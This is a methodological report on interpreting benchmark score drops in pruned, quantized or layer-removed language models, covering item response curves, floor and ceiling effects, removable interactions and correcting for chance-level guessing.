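# Floor and ceiling effects in comparing how pruning, quantization and layer removal damage a language model's abilities

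## What is measured when a weakened model is tested on two abilities

Floor and ceiling effects are distortions that occur when scores are so close to the bottom or top of a test's range that the test can't register further change. An exam that almost everyone fails, or almost everyone passes, shows little about how the students differ in ability. Both effects matter in a now common experiment on language models, the networks behind chatbots. A researcher weakens a working model, tests it before and after on several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), and compares how far each score fell. In this report, the intact model is the model before weakening, and the degraded model is the same model afterwards.

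### Pruning, quantization and layer removal

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training has adjusted, arranged in layers. Text enters the first layer as numbers, and each layer revises what it receives. The model then uses the last layer's output to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes them, and the share removed is the sparsity. The simplest rule drops the weights with the smallest absolute values. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) applied it at 10%, 25% and 50% sparsity, with no retraining afterwards. Other methods take into account what each layer computes. SparseGPT, which *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used on six models, searches for a sparse set of weights that keeps a layer's output on sample text close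 to the original. The damage depends on where the zeros fall as well as how many there are. Qwen2.5-7B's score on an instruction-following benchmark dropped from 0.72 to 0.64 when half the weights were removed and the zeros could fall anywhere. It dropped to 0.45 when exactly two weights in every group of four had to be removed.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding to one of them changes each weight slightly. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that because weights take up most of the memory a model uses, lower precision also reduces memory traffic and speeds up text generation.

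Layer removal deletes whole layers and connects the remaining ones. The model can still work because each layer adds a revision to its input instead of replacing it, so a later layer can often make some use of the output of a layer two or three places earlier. A common rule is to delete the layers whose output differs least from their input. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used this rule to remove two of the sixteen layers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model meant for phones and laptops. Many teams briefly retrain the shortened model to recover some of the loss, so a reader needs to know whether a published score was measured before or after retraining.

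### Why people compare the scores

Researchers often test weakened models to help choose one for use. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied how far they could prune a model that operates household devices. They tested pruned and retrained versions of four models on more than 19,500 instances. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, tolerated a little pruning and then declined sharply. Within a single command, the models lost the specifics, such as which device and which value, before they lost the general intent. Ning and colleagues also wrote for people choosing a model, but tested a wider range of abilities. They ran more than 35 compressed models through ten benchmarks and divided each score by the original model's score. From these ratios they concluded that compression redistributes abilities instead of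 lowering them uniformly, and they advise choosing a compression method by the ability that the application needs.

Other researchers damage a network to learn how it works. If removing a layer ruins one ability and spares another, the two presumably depend on different parts of the network. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that removing an early layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on a lookup task by as much as 0.8, while removing a later one hardly changed it. In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose removal hurt accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems included some in the middle and near the top. They inferred that retrieval and knowledge sit mainly in shallow layers while reasoning relies on deeper ones.

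Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* that layer removal takes away specific algorithmic skills. They removed layers from a Llama model and retrained it. The model kept nearly 90% of its score on benchmarks where it chose among given answers, but 63.4% on benchmarks where it had to write a solution. They also based their argument on further tests of sums and matching parentheses.

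Someone choosing a model for a product may care only about its score on the product's task, in which case the cause of a drop does not matter. But an inference about parts of the network, or a general claim that one ability is more fragile than another, requires the score to reflect the underlying ability.

### Scoring methods

Take a question with four options: which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? The options are oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide.

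The first scoring method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the given options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The testing software attaches each option to the question in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens. This sum is the option's log-likelihood. If the sums are −1.2 for nitrogen, −1.6 for oxygen, −2.9 for argon and −4.0 for carbon dioxide, the software records "nitrogen", the option with the highest sum, as the model's answer and marks it right. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method favours short options, because every further token adds another negative number to the sum. The widely used testing library that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues maintain therefore also offers a version that divides each sum by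 the option's length in bytes.

Another variant prints the options with letters and compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The choice of variant can determine whether a benchmark measures anything. Biderman and colleagues tested two models on the same science questions with both variants. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% when the software compared the answer texts and 26.6%, hardly better than guessing, when it compared letters. Mistral-7B scored higher with letters, rising from 50.1% to 72.4%.

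In the second method, the model generates an answer, and the software extracts part of it and checks whether it matches the reference exactly (exact match). The model writes one token at a time, either always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or drawing one at random in proportion to its probability (sampling). The tests in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) used both greedy decoding and sampling for generated answers, and log-likelihoods for multiple choice. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihood scoring is more common for models that have only been pretrained, because they have not yet learned a question-and-answer format, and exact match is standard for models with further training.

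An exact-match score does not separate knowing the answer from presenting it properly, which is a particular problem with degraded models. After Llama-3.2-1B lost two layers, it produced a function call that software could read on only 6% of the prompts that Dhoka and colleagues used to test tool use. A model that scores zero on such a test may still have some idea which function to call. A looser rule for extracting answers does not always help. In the mathematics tests of Ning and colleagues, the looser rule could pick up a later, irrelevant number from a pruned model's text.

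Loss on running text is the model's average negative log-likelihood per token, measured on ordinary documents rather than questions, so lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, here 8. Loss is a graded measure, whereas both of the other methods turn a graded quantity into a pass or a fail. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but an intact model and its degraded version normally share a tokenizer, so theirs can be compared directly.

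### The curve from ability to score

Educational testers long ago needed a way to connect what a pupil can do, which nobody observes, with the answers on a test. Item response theory, the branch of statistics they built for this, links the two by an S-shaped curve:

P = c + (u − c) × s(a(t − b))

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted this curve to the answers of 114 language models. They credit its basic form to Birnbaum (1968) and the lower and upper limits to Barton and Lord (1981). For a benchmark of four-option questions like the one about the atmosphere, all about equally hard, the symbols mean the following.

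- P is the probability of a right answer, and so the expected score on the whole benchmark.
- t is the underlying ability, here knowledge of elementary science. Pruning or quantization presumably lowers it.
- s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0.
- c is the chance level, the score expected from answering without any relevant ability. With four options it is 0.25.
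- u is the highest attainable score. If one answer in twenty in the key is wrong, a model that knows all the science still gets only 0.95.
- b is the difficulty, the ability at which the score lies halfway between c and u. Set b = 0. A model with t = 0 then scores 0.60, and not 0.50 as one might expect.
- a is the steepness. With a = 1, a model at t = 1 scores 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.731, or about 0.76. With a = 2 the same model scores about 0.87, because the curve climbs faster around b.

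*Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) attributes u below 1 mostly to lapses of attention when the test-takers are people. For language models, errors in the answer key may well be the cause. Land and Bikel used the upper limit to look for such errors, and 95% of the 200 questions their method ranked as most suspicious had a wrong key. The chance level depends on the kind of test. It is practically 0 when the model has to produce a number, and 0.5 on a balanced test of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

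The curve describes a single question, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a version of it to the expected score on a whole set of questions, with u = 1 and c equal to one divided by the number of options. This is exact if all the questions share the same a and b. If their difficulties vary, the average of the individual curves still rises between the same limits, but it is flatter than the individual curves.

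The scale of t has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and changing a can offset any stretching of the scale. Land and Bikel set the scale by convention, giving their panel of models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A unit of scientific knowledge therefore can't be compared with a unit of arithmetic until someone defines a common measure. The formula also treats a degraded model as a less able model on the same curve that describes intact ones. That may be roughly right for a model that recalls chemistry slightly less well, but it is doubtful for one that can no longer close a bracket.

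### Floor, ceiling and dissociation

The curve is steep around b and nearly flat at both ends. In the example, a model that slips from t = 0 to t = −1 loses 16 points out of 100, while one that slips from t = −3 to t = −4 loses only 2, going from 28 to 26. This is a floor effect: scores are so close to the lowest informative value that further damage barely lowers them. The floor of a four-option benchmark is 25 points, not zero, so a score of 28 is already close to it.

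An intact model can already score near the floor, so its score has little room to fall, or damage can push it there. Dhoka and colleagues tested four intact models, and two scored only 0.07 and 0.11 above chance on a general-knowledge benchmark. When they removed four of Llama's sixteen layers, five of the six abilities they tracked ended up at chance. They removed only two layers instead, because a useful diagnosis requires abilities that are damaged but still measurable.

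A ceiling effect occurs when scores are near the highest attainable value, where damage shows little or not at all. It hides the first part of the damage, whereas a floor effect hides the last part. In the example, the score falls only from 94 to 92 as t goes from 4 to 3. Because u is 95, a score of 94 is as high as anyone can expect, although it seems to leave six points of room.

The third term, dissociation, comes from neuropsychology. It is a pattern in which damage impairs one ability more than another, as when a stroke patient understands speech but can hardly produce it. A double dissociation adds a second patient, or a second kind of damage, with the opposite pattern. Neuropsychologists have used such patterns to argue that two abilities depend on different regions of the brain, and the studies of layer removal borrow this reasoning. On the curve, a dissociation is a difference between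 two losses of t, each on its own ability's scale, but the experiment measures only the two losses of P.

When Llama-3.2-1B lost two layers, its mathematics score fell from 0.475 to about 0.03. Its knowledge score, on four-option questions, fell from 0.32 to about 0.25, which is the score expected from guessing. The ratios of degraded to intact score are 0.07 for mathematics and 0.76 for knowledge, but the second ratio makes knowledge look sturdier than it may be because it includes points earned by chance. Dhoka and colleagues report that after subtracting the chance level, the share of knowledge retained is −0.05, effectively zero. Both abilities may have been badly damaged, but the knowledge score could fall only about seven points before reaching chance. Since equal damage can produce unequal falls, readers of such a comparison first need to establish whether a larger fall on benchmark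 B than on benchmark A shows that the treatment damaged B's ability more.

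## Why equal damage can produce unequal falls in score

### The slope of the ability-to-score curve

A small loss of ability lowers a model's score more when the ability-to-score curve is steeper at the model's current ability. The slope follows from the curve's formula, P = c + (u − c) × s(a(t − b)), where c is the chance level, u the highest attainable score, a the steepness, b the difficulty and t the ability.

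The derivative of the logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))². This fraction is the product of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is s itself, and e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 1 − s. So the derivative of s is s(1 − s). The a inside the function and the (u − c) in front of it each multiply the result:

slope = a × (u − c) × s(1 − s)

The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s is 0.5, 0.09 when s is 0.9 or 0.1, and about 0.01 when s is 0.99 or 0.01. The curve is therefore steepest at t = b, where the slope is a(u − c)/4, and it flattens towards both ends.

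The factor (u − c) makes the whole curve shallower when guessing can earn points. With a = 1 and u = 1, the score on a free-answer test, where the chance level is practically 0, falls at a maximum rate of 25 points per unit of ability. The maximum rate is 18.75 points on a four-option test and 12.5 on a two-option test.

Results tables give P but not s, so we substitute s = (P − c)/(u − c) to write the slope as a(P − c)(u − P)/(u − c). The slope is small when the score is close to either chance or the highest attainable score. At a score of 28% on the four-option test, it is only about 3 points per unit.

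### One loss of ability on three tests

Suppose that pruning lowers a model's ability by one unit on each of three tests, all with a = 1 and u = 1. Before pruning, the model's ability is far above the difficulty of an easy four-option test, slightly above that of a free-answer test, and well below that of a hard four-option test.

| Test | t − b, intact to degraded | Intact score | Degraded score | Share of score kept |
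|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, four options | 4 to 3 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 98% |
| Middling, free answer | 0.5 to −0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 61% |
| Hard, four options | −2 to −3 | 33.9% | 28.6% | 84% |

For the hard test, s(−2) is 0.119, so the score before the damage is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.119 = 0.339. After the damage, s(−3) is 0.047 and the score is 0.286.

The free-answer score falls more than ten times as far as the easy-test score, although the loss of ability is the same. If each test had 200 questions, the degraded model would lose about 4 right answers on the easy test, 49 on the free-answer test and 11 on the hard one. Dividing by the intact score, as Ning and colleagues did, does not change the ranking. If the two four-option tests covered general knowledge and the free-answer test covered arithmetic, a reader would probably conclude that pruning ruins arithmetic but spares knowledge. This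 combination of tests is realistic, since Dhoka and colleagues also tested knowledge with four options and mathematics with written answers.

Unequal damage can also produce equal falls in score. The model would have to lose about 3.4 units of ability on the easy test for that score to fall as far as the free-answer score does here. The hard test score can't fall that far, because the intact model scores only 9 points above chance on it.

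The fall in score also depends on the steepness of the curve relating score to ability. The curve is flatter for a benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty, so the same loss of ability lowers the score less, even when the score starts in the middle of the range.

### Loftus's argument

Memory researchers encountered this problem long before researchers began pruning language models. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) discusses 2 × 2 designs, which are experiments with two factors that each have two levels. The factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Testing two models before and after pruning is a 2 × 2 design, and an interaction means that one model's score falls further than the other's.

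Loftus imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is worse after the longer delay, and it drops more in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't by itself show faster forgetting, because forgetting is a loss of stored information and the experiment measures the probability of a right answer. Loftus drew four possible relations between the two, all of which fit the same four scores. If the relation is a straight line, the condition with the larger drop in score also lost more information. The other three relations are curves that rise steeply and then level off. Depending on the curve's exact shape, that condition lost more information than the other, the same amount or less.

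An interaction is removable if it disappears when the scores are converted to another scale that preserves their order. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a numerical example. If we apply it to two models, the strong model's score would fall from 16 to 4 and the weak model's from 4 to 1, which are falls of 12 and 3. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the strong model's score would fall from 4 to 2 and the weak model's from 2 to 0, so both would fall by 2.

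A crossover interaction remains under every such change of scale. Suppose model R scores higher than model S before pruning and lower afterwards. An order-preserving change of scale can stretch or squeeze the gaps between scores, but it can't change which of two scores is higher, so R loses more than S on any such scale. The same is true of a model whose score falls with pruning while the other's rises.

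Knowing the general shape of the curve helps only to a limited extent. If the curve only levels off, as in the memory example, some interactions without a crossover are safe to interpret. If it is S-shaped, like the ability-to-score curve, only crossovers are safe, because part of the curve bends one way and part the other. Loftus adds that a researcher who knows the exact function and its parameters can avoid the problem by converting the scores and analysing the result. Equal falls are no safer to interpret than unequal ones, because when both factors have an effect, equal falls in score may come from unequal losses in ability.

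Larger designs allow one more check, which Loftus takes from Krantz and Tversky (1971). Imagine three models on one benchmark, each under heavy, medium and light pruning, with these scores:

| Model | Heavy | Medium | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

No change of scale can remove the interaction in these scores, even though no two rows or columns cross. Suppose the effects of model and pruning simply added up on some hidden scale. The strong model under medium pruning beats the middle one under light pruning (0.70 against 0.65), so the step from middle to strong would be larger than the step from medium to light. The middle model under heavy pruning beats the weak one under medium pruning (0.45 against 0.35), so the step from weak to middle would be larger than the step from heavy to medium. Together,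 these mean that the step from weak to strong would be larger than the step from heavy to light, so the strong model under heavy pruning would beat the weak one under light pruning. It actually scores lower (0.50 against 0.55).

### The smallest of three effects

A 2 × 2 table contains two main effects (the average difference between the rows and the average difference between the columns) and an interaction. Garcia-Marques and colleagues proved that if the interaction is larger than the smaller main effect, no order-preserving change of scale can remove it. If it is smaller, some such change removes it, and if the two are equal, the case is borderline.

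The rule compares sums of pairs of scores. For scores of 16, 4, 4 and 1, the difference between the models is (16 + 4) − (4 + 1) = 15, the difference due to pruning is also (16 + 4) − (4 + 1) = 15, and the interaction is (16 + 1) − (4 + 4) = 9. The interaction is the smallest of the three, and taking logarithms did remove it.

The rule also applies to main effects, so the smallest of the three effects is always open to doubt. Suppose that one model falls from 16 to 1 while the other stays at 4. The interaction is now 15, but the models' total scores, 17 and 8, differ by only 9. On the logarithmic scale, the first model's scores are 4 and 0, and the second's are 2 and 2. The interaction remains, but the models' average scores are now equal. The smallest effect in raw points is open to doubt even if its p-value is very small.

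Garcia-Marques and colleagues also extend Loftus's argument to experiments in which the measure itself is linear. In their example, runners receive a free place in a 5 km race either three months or one week ahead, and train with or without a friend. Early notice adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, regardless of the other factor. Runners who train 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week finish in 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes. A friend therefore saves 5 minutes for runners with late notice and 1 minute for those with early notice. This interaction arises because each additional weekly run improves the finishing time by less than the one before.

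Pruning may work similarly. Removing weights first disturbs the activations passed between layers, and the ability may depend nonlinearly on that disturbance. If so, even a perfect measure of ability would not show whether pruning had disturbed two models' activations equally.

### Floors and ceilings as the visible part of the problem

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, worked through a forgetting experiment with invented data. People study some words once and others five times, and then try to recall them after a few hours or after two days. To connect recall with memory, they assumed an S-shaped curve:

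probability of recall = 1 − exp(−(information/50)^6)

Suppose that two groups of words each lose 25 units of information over two days. For words studied five times, information falls from 80 to 55 units and recall falls from nearly 100% to 83%. For words studied once, information falls from 60 to 35 units and recall falls from 95% to 11%. The words studied once seem to be forgotten much faster, even though both groups lose the same amount of information.

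Researchers can just as easily mistake unequal losses for equal ones. On the same curve, recall falls from 99.9% to 60% with a loss of about 20 units of information, and from 60% to 20% with a loss of about 10. A researcher who saw these two nearly equal falls might well conclude that the rate of forgetting does not depend on how well people learned the words.

Some of these scores are close to 0 or 100%, so a careful researcher would be suspicious of them. Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that the problem is more general, because any nonlinear relation between process and score makes equal changes in the process produce unequal changes in the score. They borrow an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, and neither speed nor time is near a limit.

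Equal damage can also produce unequal falls in score in the middle of a benchmark's range. On a free-answer test with a = 1, losing one unit of ability takes a model from 82% to 62%, and losing a second takes it from 62% to 38%. Two models that start at 82% and 62% and suffer equal damage therefore differ by about 5 points in their decline, although 82% would not usually be considered a ceiling. Excluding scores near the ends of the range reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

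Extreme scores also make it harder to interpret graphs whose lines touch without crossing, which sometimes happens because one condition shows no change. Loftus counted these patterns as crossovers. Wagenmakers and colleagues call them borderline, because the argument holds only if the change is exactly zero, and small changes are very hard to detect when performance is at chance or at ceiling. If one model drops from 80% to 50% on a four-option benchmark and another stays at 26%, near chance, the second may have been as badly damaged as the first.

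Few researchers seem to take this into account. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised a removable interaction, meaning one that a change of scale can remove. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned the issue. Of 66 significant 2 × 2 interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, four were clearly or apparently non-removable.

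A change of scale can also reverse an interaction that looks large. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company that offers mentoring to reduce resignations. Mentoring lowered the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. It helped on-site workers more in percentage points, with a drop of 13.9 against 3.4, but helped remote workers more in proportion, cutting their resignations by 76% against 30%. Remote workers also had the larger drop in log-odds, 1.46 against 0.59, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the share who quit.

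Rohrer and Arslan think the right scale depends on the question. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. If it wants to know how mentoring affects job satisfaction, and expects conditions to change, log-odds may be better. Anyone comparing how fragile a pruned model's abilities are likewise needs to justify their choice of scale.

### Statistical tests and larger samples

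The usual test for an interaction also assumes a scale, so a significant result does not by itself settle the matter. Domingue, Trejo and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions between Polygenic Scores and Environments*, drew a graded outcome that rises with a genetic score along parallel lines for two environments. When they reduced the outcome to pass or fail and fitted a straight-line model, the fitted lines were no longer parallel, which created a false interaction.

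Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often a test detects an interaction that doesn't exist. They simulated 10,000 data sets per setting, each with 250 to 1,000 observations and no true interaction. At the usual significance threshold, a sound test should give a false alarm in 5% of them. For pass-or-fail outcomes, logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, had a false alarm rate of 5% in the settings they compared directly. The straight-line model matched this when half the outcomes were passes, but its rate was far too high when the expected pass rate was 88%. With two equally strong factors, its rate was too high at every sample size once the pass rate exceeded 75%. Weaker factors raised the rate less in small samples.

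The false interaction comes from the cubic term in the logistic function, which is approximately 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 near x = 0. Let x = k + mF + nG, where F and G are the two factors and k sets the overall pass rate. There is no FG term in x, but x³ contains 6kmnFG, so the probability of a pass contains −kmnFG/8. In a straight-line model, this term naturally appears in the interaction coefficient. It is zero when k = 0, which is a pass rate of one half, and grows as the pass rate moves away from there. At very extreme rates, the approximation breaks down and the bias shrinks again.

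Even a benchmark with 10,000 questions does not reduce the bias, because the bias comes from the scale on which scores are measured. Larger samples shrink the uncertainty around it, so the false interaction becomes more statistically significant.

Domingue and colleagues also simulated censored outcomes, in which every value below a floor is recorded as the floor. The straight-line model's false-alarm rate rose as the floor cut off more of the data, and as the sample grew. Tobit regression, which treats a value at the floor as "this or lower", kept the rate at 5%. Rohrer and Arslan found a similar result with a ceiling. Two parallel lines appeared to diverge, and a model that accounted for the ceiling removed the false interaction.

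These remedies work because the fitted model matches the process that generated the data. Ordinary logistic regression has no chance level, so it does not match a four-option test. In the three-test example, equal damage lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1.00 on the free-answer test but by only 0.25 on the hard four-option test. A researcher who replaced the straight line with logistic regression would therefore still find an interaction.

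### Two benchmarks have two curves

Loftus's argument shows that a crossover can't be an artefact of the scale, provided that a single curve connects process and score in all four cells of the table. That assumption is reasonable for one memory test under two conditions, and roughly so for two models on one benchmark. But arithmetic and general knowledge are different abilities, and their benchmarks differ in questions, difficulty and often chance level, so each has its own curve.

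When both curves are unknown, almost any pair of declines is compatible with equal damage. For example, if arithmetic falls from 80% to 20% and knowledge from 70% to 65%, one can define a separate ability scale for each, with the higher score as 1 and the lower score as 0. Both scales preserve the order of the scores and fit the data, and both abilities lose one unit. Testing more levels of pruning doesn't help if both scores fall at every step, because one can assign the successive levels abilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on both scales.

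Two tests' scores can cross even when the damage is equal and the curves are ordinary. The earlier free-answer test falls from 62.2% to 37.8% when the model loses one unit. Suppose a four-option test has the same steepness, and the intact model stands at t − b = −0.2 on it. After a loss of one unit, its score falls from 58.8% to 42.4%, so the free-answer test starts ahead and ends behind. The rule of Garcia-Marques and colleagues would count this interaction as safe, because the interaction (8.0 points) is larger than the difference between the tests (1.2 points). But the rule also assumes that both tests share one curve, which these do not.

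The scores can even make the more damaged ability look sturdier. If the model loses 1.3 units on the four-option test instead of 1, its score there falls to 38.7%, still above the 37.8% on the free-answer test. The scores cross as before, although the model has lost more on the four-option test.

A few patterns hold even when each score is rescaled separately. If one score rises while the other falls, the damage has affected the two abilities differently. The same is true if one kind of damage lowers the arithmetic score more than a second kind does but lowers the knowledge score less. A score that stays the same is weaker evidence, because it may be at a floor or ceiling. Floors and ceilings can also hide this kind of reversal. Rohrer and Arslan point out in the preprint of their article that even a crossover disappears if the lines cross outside the range that the test can record.

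Letting the curves from ability to score take any shape may make the sceptic's case too easy. A drop from 80% to 20% on one benchmark is very unlikely to reflect the same loss as a drop from 70% to 65% on a similar one, and very different curves are less plausible when the tasks match in format, chance level and intact score. Researchers can also estimate the curves, as Land and Bikel did. Loftus considered the problem solved in that case, but estimating the curves doesn't establish that a unit of one ability equals a unit of another. If arithmetic and knowledge each lose one unit on Land and Bikel's scale, the damage is equal only relative to the spread of ability in their panel of models. A panel with a wider spread of arithmetic ability would make the same damage to arithmetic look smaller.

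## Finding the real chance level and correcting for it

The chance level c is the easiest quantity in the ability-to-score curve to find, and often the only one that a reader can work out from a published table. Finding it still takes care, because the figure most people assume can be wrong by ten points or more.

### From 1/k to a measured floor

On a test with k options, the nominal chance level is 1/k, the average score of a model that picks each option with equal probability. Damaged models rarely pick options evenly, so the next step is to check the answer key.

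Suppose a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of its answers that fall on each option, and r₁, r₂ and so on the shares of questions for which each option is right. Its expected score is

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + q_k r_k

If the answer key is balanced, every r is 1/k, so the sum is also 1/k however often the model picks each option. Otherwise, the sum depends on how often the model picks each one. BoolQ is a benchmark of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. In the part that most people test on, "yes" is right for 62.17% of the questions, according to *BoolQ* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 62%, one that always answers "no" scores 38%, and one that mixes the two without regard to the question should score somewhere in between.

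BoolQ seems unusual in having an uneven answer key. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) counted how often each option was correct in four commonsense benchmarks and found a nearly even split in all of them. They also tested Google's open model Gemma 3 12B with and without the question text.

| Benchmark | 1/k | Commonest answer in key | Score without question | Score with question |
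|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continue a passage) | 25% | 25.4% | 64.6% | 79.2% |
| Winogrande (fill a blank) | 50% | 50.4% | 49.8% | 58.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 50.5% | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| Global PIQA, English part | 50% | 50.0% | 79.7% | 84.6% |

On three of the four tests, the model gets most of its score without seeing the question. An early language model wrote the wrong continuations in HellaSwag, and an automatic check found implausible ones in 85% of the questions, so the sensible continuation stands out. The score also depends on how the question is removed. When Chizhov and colleagues replaced it with filler Latin, the HellaSwag score was 52.3% instead of 64.6%. A third method is to shuffle the questions, so that each set of options follows a question from elsewhere in the test.

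Training a model to answer from the options alone raises its question-free score. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. It reached 39% on MMLU, a four-option test of exam questions, and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it reached 41%, compared with 23% without the training. The trained score shows how much the options reveal about the answer, but an ordinary model may not use all of that information, so anyone running a comparison should measure the question-free score on their own model.

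For most purposes, 65% isn't HellaSwag's chance level, because telling a sensible sentence from nonsense is itself an ability that damage can remove. In tests by Chizhov and colleagues, the question-free score ranged from about 32% for a weak model with 1.5 billion weights to about 70% for one with 32 billion, so it isn't a fixed floor. It still helps show how much of a score depends on reading the question, provided the tester measures it separately on the intact and degraded models.

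The most direct way to find out how far a score can fall is to test a model damaged beyond use. Some published pruning tables happen to include one. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) lists two LLaMA models with 70% of their weights removed by Wanda, a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. The models scored 28.9% and 31.1% on HellaSwag with the question in place. They scored 14.2% and 16.2% on OpenBookQA and about 18% on ARC-Challenge, both four-option science tests. *SparseLLM* (2024) reports almost the same scores on those two tests, 15.4% and 18.2%, for a model with 75% of its weights removed.

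These scores are too far below 25% to be explained by bad luck. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so guessing would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and 15% is about five standard errors below 25%. The models probably still preferred short or common phrases, which are more often wrong in these tests. If a model falls from 31% to 20% on OpenBookQA, then with c at 25% it has lost 183% of its above-chance score, which makes no sense. With c at 15%, it has lost 69%. Where the nominal and measured floors differ this much, it's safest to report both results.

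### A model that settles on one option

When answer options are labelled with letters, a weak model often picks the same letter repeatedly. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) describes 13 models that seemed to favour the answer "yes", which was labelled A. After the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of the models still chose A, whatever answer it labelled.

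Models may favour "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences, so a model that fails to process the question can still give it a high probability as the next token. In a test of this idea reported in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), small models favoured "I" when the labels included both "A" and "I". When all the labels were letters of similar frequency, the models leaned more towards certain positions in the list. Damage can evidently produce the same kind of bias. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some models kept predicting one option after many of their layers were removed.

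A model that always picks the same letter scores that letter's share of the answer key. If C is correct for 31 of 100 questions and A for 19, a model that always picks C scores 31% and one that always picks A scores 19%, though neither score reflects any knowledge.

The effect can be large on BoolQ. The two heavily pruned LLaMA models scored 59.7% and 61.6%, while the badly damaged model in *SparseLLM* scored 46.7%. By the formula above, a model that ignores the question scores 0.622q + 0.378(1 − q), where q is its share of "yes" answers. Such a model would get these three scores by answering "yes" 90%, 98% and 36% of the time, respectively.

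Averaging the accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" with the accuracy on those whose right answer is "no" corrects for an unbalanced answer key. A blind model that answers "yes" with frequency q scores q on the first group and 1 − q on the second, so its average is always 50%. With k answer letters, the average over the k groups is always 1/k.

A model that keeps choosing the same letter can also have more ability than its score shows. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that Falcon-7B scored 24.7% on MMLU, which looks like guessing. When the researchers asked each question four times, with every option appearing once under every letter, and combined the results, the score rose to 33.3%. The same method raised Llama-2-7B's score on ARC from 36.0% to 55.8%. It requires four times as many queries, but it's worth doing before concluding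 that a degraded model has no ability left.

### Subtracting chance

The correction for guessing follows from a simple picture. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest, where it is right with probability c. Its score is

P = K + (1 − K)c

and solving for K gives

K = (P − c)/(1 − c)

The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used this rescaling to set the score expected from guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100.

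For a comparison before and after damage, the factor 1 − c cancels. The above-chance decline is the fall in score divided by the intact model's score minus the chance level:

above-chance decline = (P_intact − P_degraded)/(P_intact − c)

Many papers, including Shrestha and colleagues, report "retention" by dividing by the intact score without subtracting the chance level, c. Multiplying the proportional loss by P_intact/(P_intact − c) gives the chance-corrected loss. The multiplier is 1 when c is 0, and it grows quickly as the intact score approaches chance. In each row below, the model "retains 80% of its accuracy".

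| Test | Fall in score | Chance level used | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 65% to 52% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Yes/no | 85% to 68% | 50% | 51% |
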